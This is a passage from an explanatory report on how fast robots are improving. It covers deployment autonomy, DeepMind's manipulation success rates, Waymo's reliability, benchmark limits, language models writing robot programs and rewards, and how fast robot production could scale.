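Many deployments fall in between. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people taking over remotely in many unusual cases. If a robot needs a person for a fraction f of its working time, one operator can look after at most

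1/f

robots. At 5% that is 20 robots, and at 50% it is only two. In practice the number is lower, because two robots can need help at once.

The best-documented autonomous work by a humanoid is the Mercedes-Benz pilot, in which Apollo 2 robots sorted brackets at plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes the work as autonomous and says the robot could correct its mistakes without human intervention. If the 96% refers to individual parts, a robot that handles 500 in a shift gets about 20 wrong, so the plant still needs a way to catch those errors.

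The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain cite this as evidence on autonomous cable insertion, which they consider notable because cables can twist and sag. Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour in an unedited video, with more than 95% accuracy but at about a quarter of a worker's speed. As far as Rivière and Denain knew, the robot wasn't yet doing that job in a real warehouse.

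In all three jobs, people can arrange the workplace around the robot, so there is much less reason to give it a human shape. Rivière and Denain found that a humanoid is rarely the best design for industrial work.

Humanoids have also run half-marathons, but a record time is weak evidence about how well a robot can use its hands, because a runner doesn't have to pick anything up, judge how hard to squeeze it or work out where it belongs. A 21-km race takes roughly 20,000 steps, nearly all alike, on a road that doesn't move underfoot. Developers can train robots for this kind of movement in simulation.

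### Hands and grippers

Google DeepMind published unusually detailed results for Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The table gives the 11 success rates from the company's charts, as reported in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The same trained model controlled all three setups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
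| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

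DeepMind acknowledged that manipulation with many fingers "remains challenging". The SharpaWave hands averaged 49% and the gripper averaged 81%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the gripper was given different tasks, which didn't include tying a trash bag.

The light bulb comparison is more informative because both tasks used the same hand. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread and keep it straight while turning, whereas the socket keeps the bulb aligned during unscrewing. At these success rates, a robot would replace a bulb about 33% of the time (0.92 × 0.36), if the two steps were independent and it had only one try at each.

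Picking things up from the floor was also much harder than taking them from a shelf. Both jobs end with the same kind of grasp, but to reach the floor the robot has to crouch and keep its balance while its arm moves. Parada admitted that the robots still needed to move faster.

Poor control of the hands and arms caused only some of the failures. In DeepMind's tests, its ER 2 planner scored 60.0% when it directed a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a real robot and 74.0% when it directed a human operator. About a quarter of the attempts still failed with the human operator.

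Nobody outside Google DeepMind has published results from the same 11 tests for the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5. The company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is the smaller model that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) tests it on robots that appeared only in the last stage of its training, and compares it with the previous version as both receive more hours of data per task.

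| New robot | Previous version, start to finish | On-Device 2, start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

With the least data, On-Device 2 did better than the old version, and it improved more as data was added. This is good evidence that a better pretrained model makes a new robot easier to teach, but it isn't evidence that the robot can do new tasks without being taught. The model card lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

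The card also doesn't give the number of attempts. A result of 53.3% could mean 8 successes out of 15, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The improvement over 6.7% would still be too large to explain by luck.

### Tests from outside the companies

The most-quoted independent result is still the 12.4% success rate on full tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K, which eWeek reported in April 2026. That is much lower than DeepMind's results, but the low score may reflect the length of the chores as much as a lack of basic skill. The Franka arms in DeepMind's tests averaged 81%. If a simulated chore has ten steps that must all succeed, a robot that completes each step 81% of the time will finish the chore 12% of the time.

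RoboArena has volunteers compare pairs of policies on physical robots. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that this kind of tournament suits robotics because trials are expensive and comparing pairs reduces how many are needed. Letting many people choose the tests also makes it harder for developers to train for those tests.

The results become ratings like those of chess players. In the usual Elo system, a policy with a rating D points above its opponent's should win a share of

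1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. This is useful for choosing between two policies, but a rating doesn't tell a buyer how often the robot drops a cup. If every policy became twice as reliable overnight, the ratings might hardly change.

The tournament also depends on volunteers finishing the evaluations they are assigned. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often didn't. That could distort the ratings badly if the missing evaluations weren't random. If a policy wins half of its contests, and its developers abandon half of those it is losing, it will appear to win two-thirds, which would add about 120 points to its rating.

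Neither BEHAVIOR-1K nor RoboArena can show how good the best robots are. BEHAVIOR-1K measures absolute success, but only in simulation. RoboArena uses real robots but measures only relative performance. Companies such as DeepMind also share their strongest robot models only with selected partners, so outsiders can't enter them in a public test.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have been tested for much longer than household robots. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and by October 2010 its cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and to anyone in San Francisco in 2024. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

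It therefore took about ten years to get from long supervised drives to an unsupervised public service. A car has fewer things to control than a two-armed robot, mainly its steering and speed, and it has to avoid contact rather than make it. Both differences suggest that kitchen work should be harder to automate than driving. But a robot can usually stop when it's unclear how to handle a cup. A broken cup is also much less serious than a crash, so a home robot could be worth buying long before it is as reliable as a car has to be.

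Waymo also has much better published evidence of reliability than any household robot. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo employees led the study, but it passed peer review and the company publishes the underlying crash data.

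Even 56.7 million miles isn't enough to compare death rates with those of human drivers. American drivers are involved in a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect fewer than one death over that distance. A cautious household robot might need a similarly long record before anyone could say how often it seriously hurts people.

Waymo uses a world model to practise for events that its cars rarely or never meet. It adapted the Waymo World Model from Genie 3 and announced it in February 2026. The model simulates what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would detect. Engineers can change the car's movements, the road layout or the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the street.

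Waymo's simulator is close to a world model in the strict sense because the simulated scene responds to the car's movements. But it doesn't drive the car, and Waymo had a commercial service for years before announcing it, so the service is not evidence that robots need such a model. The simulator will be most useful for rare events, where Waymo has the least real data to check its accuracy.

Rivière and Denain note that robotaxis operate only in certain areas and sometimes with human monitoring. When a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and the power cut produced too many requests at once. One operator therefore can't supervise many robots if the same problem makes them all need help.

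Autonomous driving has been easier outside cities. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of autonomous trucks that work around the clock in remote mines. Unlike a taxi company, a mine owner can keep pedestrians off the road.

### How fast are robots improving?

The best-known comparison of progress across fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR found that horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was doubling about every 20 months.

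Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months becomes 8 times as long, while one that doubles every 6 months becomes about 1,000 times as long.

The comparison has serious limits as evidence about robots. METR's driving data came from Tesla owners who recorded when they had to take over, and some drivers take over sooner than others. Tesla's system also differs from Waymo's, and driving doesn't involve handling objects.

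A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for a car. Suppose a driver has to take over at random moments, on average once every T hours. The probability of a drive of t hours without an intervention is

P = e^(−t/T).

If a self-driving car needs help at random moments, on average once every 10 hours, it has a 50% chance of driving for 6.9 hours without help. For a 99.9% chance, the drive can last only 36 seconds. Doubling the average time between requests for help doubles both figures. The time a car can drive on its own can therefore be long at 50% reliability and very short at the reliability passengers expect.

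The same formula gives a rough idea of progress with robot arms. On the Dexmate robot, the success rate of DeepMind's On-Device model rose from 33.3% to 75.6% between versions. If failures happened at a constant rate during each task, the average time between them nearly quadrupled on the Dexmate and slightly more than quadrupled on the SO101. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* dates the first On-Device model to shortly after March 2025, so the two versions are a little over a year apart. At that pace, the average time between failures would have doubled every six or seven months.

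This is much faster than METR's figure for driving and close to the slow end of its range for software. But it comes from comparing just two versions of one company's model, and the SO101's starting success rate is so low that one more success could change its figure a lot. The tasks may also have been chosen when the older model was known to struggle. Even at this pace, the Dexmate would need about eight more doublings, or more than four years, to go from 75.6% to 99.9% success on the same tasks.

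DeepMind's planner improved at a similar pace when it directed a real robot. Its score rose from 48.6% with ER 1.6, released in April 2026, to 60.0% with ER 2 at the end of July. Under the same assumption, the time between failures grew by about 40% in less than four months. These results are encouraging, but METR had far more measurements for language models, taken over several years.

Forecasts by people in the field have been wrong in both directions. After robots completed many of his Robot Olympics tasks within months, Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. Published results are well short of that. The robots that exceed 90% mostly do so on tasks they have trained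 for, and most robots are still slower than people.

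## Can language models advance robotics by writing code and doing research?

People write the software for robots, build their simulators and decide what to reward. Language models are now good at writing software, so they could advance robotics without controlling a robot directly. In the example of the cup and the dishwasher, a model could write a program that controls the robot, a simulated kitchen for a policy to practise in, or the reward the policy learns from.

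A frontier model can also help control a robot more directly. According to *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), it can guide a trained policy, supply a geometric guide for the movement, or command the joints itself. A finished program, by contrast, can often run without the model that wrote it.

### Write, run, revise

In 2022 a project called Code as Policies had language models write robot programs out of ready-made functions. Some of these functions carried out much of a task on their own. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that stacks objects in a given order.

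*Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards instead. For the cup, a reward might be

r = 10s − d − 0.1F,

where s is 1 if the cup is in the rack and 0 otherwise, d is its distance from the rack in metres, and F is the gripping force in newtons. A policy trains on this reward in simulation, and the language model then revises the formula using statistics from the training. If the cup often arrived crushed, the model could increase the penalty on force. Eureka's rewards worked at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated tasks and on 15 of 20 in another. The loop was practical because the simulator could run thousands of attempts a minute.

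Newer systems revise whole programs. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A language model receives the task, a list of functions it can call and notes from earlier tasks. It writes a program in Python.
2. The program runs in simulation with the objects in several different positions. Software records what went into and came out of each function, along with camera images.
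3. The model looks through these records for the cause of any failure. In one case, a robot could see a radio on a table but couldn't get to it. The program kept sending the robot to a spot too close to the table, and the collision-avoidance software refused to go there.
4. The model rewrites the part that failed. For the radio, it made the robot try approaching from other directions.
5. The new program runs, and the cycle repeats until it works well enough or the budget runs out.
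6. Another copy of the model tests any fix that might be useful elsewhere. If it works, the fix goes into a library for later tasks.

The researchers then test the result on arrangements of objects that the model didn't use for debugging.

### Better models write better robot programs

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2025, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Programs written by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate in one attempt. The models did worse when they had to use basic functions instead of convenient ones. They did better when they could read error messages and try again. Adding raw camera images to the text feedback hurt their performance, while adding a written description of what had changed in the scene improved it.

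Models have improved a lot since then. Lu and colleagues ran ASPIRE with 12 language models on ten simulated tasks, using the same robot, functions and tests for each model. The programs succeeded 15% of the time when GPT-6 Luna wrote them, 56% when Claude Opus 4.6 did and 99% when Claude Opus 5.5 did. ASPIRE with Opus 5.5 also succeeded every time on two BEHAVIOR-1K tasks. Those tasks only involve finding and picking up one object, so the result isn't comparable with the 12.4% success rate on whole chores.

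The better models sometimes found different strategies. One task was to put an upright book under a shelf that was too low for the robot's hand to fit under while holding the book. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of attempts.

This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that progress in language models can carry over to physical tasks, because only the language model changed. It also shows that the controller doesn't have to be a language model, just as an engineer can program a robot without moving its arm. On the three questions about recipe, knowledge and competence, ASPIRE shows that a language model's knowledge can help a robot, but not that the training recipe for text works for movement. The knowledge that carries over is mostly about programming, geometry and finding faults, while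 people supplied the functions that recognize objects, plan grasps and move the arm.

The evidence from physical robots is more limited. ASPIRE's program for lifting a soda can succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with notes from simulation and 13 of 20 without them. For opening and pushing a drawer, it succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts with the notes and none of 20 without them. ASPIRE also had GPT-6 Astra solve a Rubik's Cube with two robot arms. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to 3 as the model wrote down what it had learned, but the last cube cost about $72 in model fees. A person had to scramble the cube and reset the scene each time.

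### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much Claude helps people program a robot they have never used. Eight employees who weren't robotics experts split into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, which was surprisingly hard.

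Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt most of the same tasks without human help. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

However, Opus 4.7 still couldn't write a program that fetched the ball, and neither could the human teams. After some practice, people could nudge the ball home with the handheld controller, but they had to notice when it went off course and quickly adjust the robot's next movement. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball. None of the tasks required the model to write the low-level control that moves the robot's legs. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can quickly learn to operate a robot that already works, which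 is useful but much easier than writing the control that makes it work.

### Which jobs suit this route?

Language models that write robot programs seem most promising for jobs where the robot and workspace stay the same but the objects vary. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this variational automation in *GaP*. Their coding agents connect ready-made modules for seeing, grasping and moving into a graph, then run the job in simulation and change whatever fails.

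The agents' first graph for making popcorn on a stove succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. The simulator showed that the gripper was missing the pan, so the agents changed how the robot planned its grasp. They then set the vision module to look for the handle and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 physical attempts. The learning took up to two and a half hours, most of it spent running the simulator. On a simulated crate-washing job, the agents' graph succeeded in 143 of 150 attempts, compared with 148 for an expert's.

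A fixed workspace helps because people can give the agents models of the objects and the range of their possible positions. The agents can then build an accurate simulation, and the finished program may run thousands of times. In an unfamiliar home, the robot would have to work out all of this itself, and it might load that home's dishwasher only once.

Many of these programs fail at harder tasks, even in a fixed workspace. *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on six industrial jobs in simulation, with and without the graph system and its library of skills. The table shows success rates on the easier version of each job.

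| Job | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with graph system | Graph written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tools | 0% | 27% | 47% |
| Hanging tools | 17% | 33% | 87% |
| Meshing gears | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Packing syringes | 0% | 33% | 87% |
| Inserting a cable | 0% | 37% | 87% |
| Routing a cable | 3% | 37% | 47% |

The last two columns use the same skills, so the difference between the columns comes from how well the model chose, connected and adjusted those skills. A newer model might close much of that gap, as happened with ASPIRE. But the human-written programs also failed often, which suggests that the skills themselves need to improve. On the harder version of cable insertion, where even the human-written graph succeeded only 30% of the time, errors in planning or carrying out the movement caused 96% of failures.

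Chen and colleagues got much better results with a real robot, which inserted USB-C cables in 121 of 130 trials. The graph for this task used existing modules to align the plug, feel for the port and push the plug in, so the agents didn't have to work out these delicate steps themselves. Language models may be starting to work out such steps too. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a coding agent using Claude Fable that wrote programs with force feedback for contact-heavy tasks.

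Simulating contact is also hard when nobody has measured the objects. Lorica describes a test in which a model watched a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar and built a simulation of the job. In one trial the real robot then knocked the bar over, because the video didn't show how heavy it was.

Chen and colleagues' system is also slow. After tuning, it could fill 124 simulated grocery orders an hour, while they give the industry standard as 500 units. CaP-X, ASPIRE and the studies by Chen and colleagues also share several authors, including Ken Goldberg and Nvidia's Jim Fan, so they don't independently confirm one another.

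### Would automated research solve robotics?

Some people expect AI systems to automate AI research. If they did, they could design better robot models and simulators much faster than people can, and robotics might be solved soon afterwards. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 makes this argument more plausible, since the newer model wrote better robot programs without any new hardware.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale with physical robots. People first helped coding agents build software that resets each task and checks whether the robot succeeded. The agents then read research papers, chose training methods, ran experiments and shared what worked. Their policies reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, but the robot could retry up to eight times. If attempts were independent, a 40% chance of success on each would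 be enough to reach 99%.

All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for this task from about five hours to two, a speedup of only about 2.5 times. The robots also sat idle while the agents read logs and wrote code. Faster language models would reduce this idle time, but not the time the robots need to push the block.

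Suppose physical work takes up a share q of a research project, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then becomes

1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

times as fast. If q is 30%, making everything else ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 2.7. Even infinitely fast software work would bring this only to 3.3.

Physical testing can take up a much larger share of the time. Lorica reports that agents at Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, analysed 500 events from real operations and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. The company then tested the fixes in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower, and the third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour. Even instantaneous analysis would have shortened the whole process by only 4%, and without the tests the company could have installed a fix that slowed the robots.

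Better research could reduce the physical work that robotics needs. A more accurate simulator would replace some trials, and a better learning method would need less data. ACE Robotics estimates that 10 million hours of recordings are needed. Collecting them would take 1,000 robots 625 days, but a method that needed only a tenth as much data would cut that to about two months. Nobody knows whether automated researchers would find such a method, but people learn new physical tasks from far less data than robots do, so it doesn't seem impossible.

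### How fast could robot production grow?

Even a perfect controller would need robots to run on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), Epoch AI estimates how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
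| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is unreliable, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other machines used them.

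Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027 and money is almost unlimited. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would add only one for every few hundred workers annually.

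These estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Highly capable AI managers or robot workers could therefore make production grow faster, although the first new factories would still take time to build.

Manufacturing limits how many robots can work but doesn't determine whether one robot can do a job. This limit matters less for robot arms, because factories already have many that can run better programs. If language models mainly make arms easier to program, they could change factory work well before manufacturers can build millions of humanoids.
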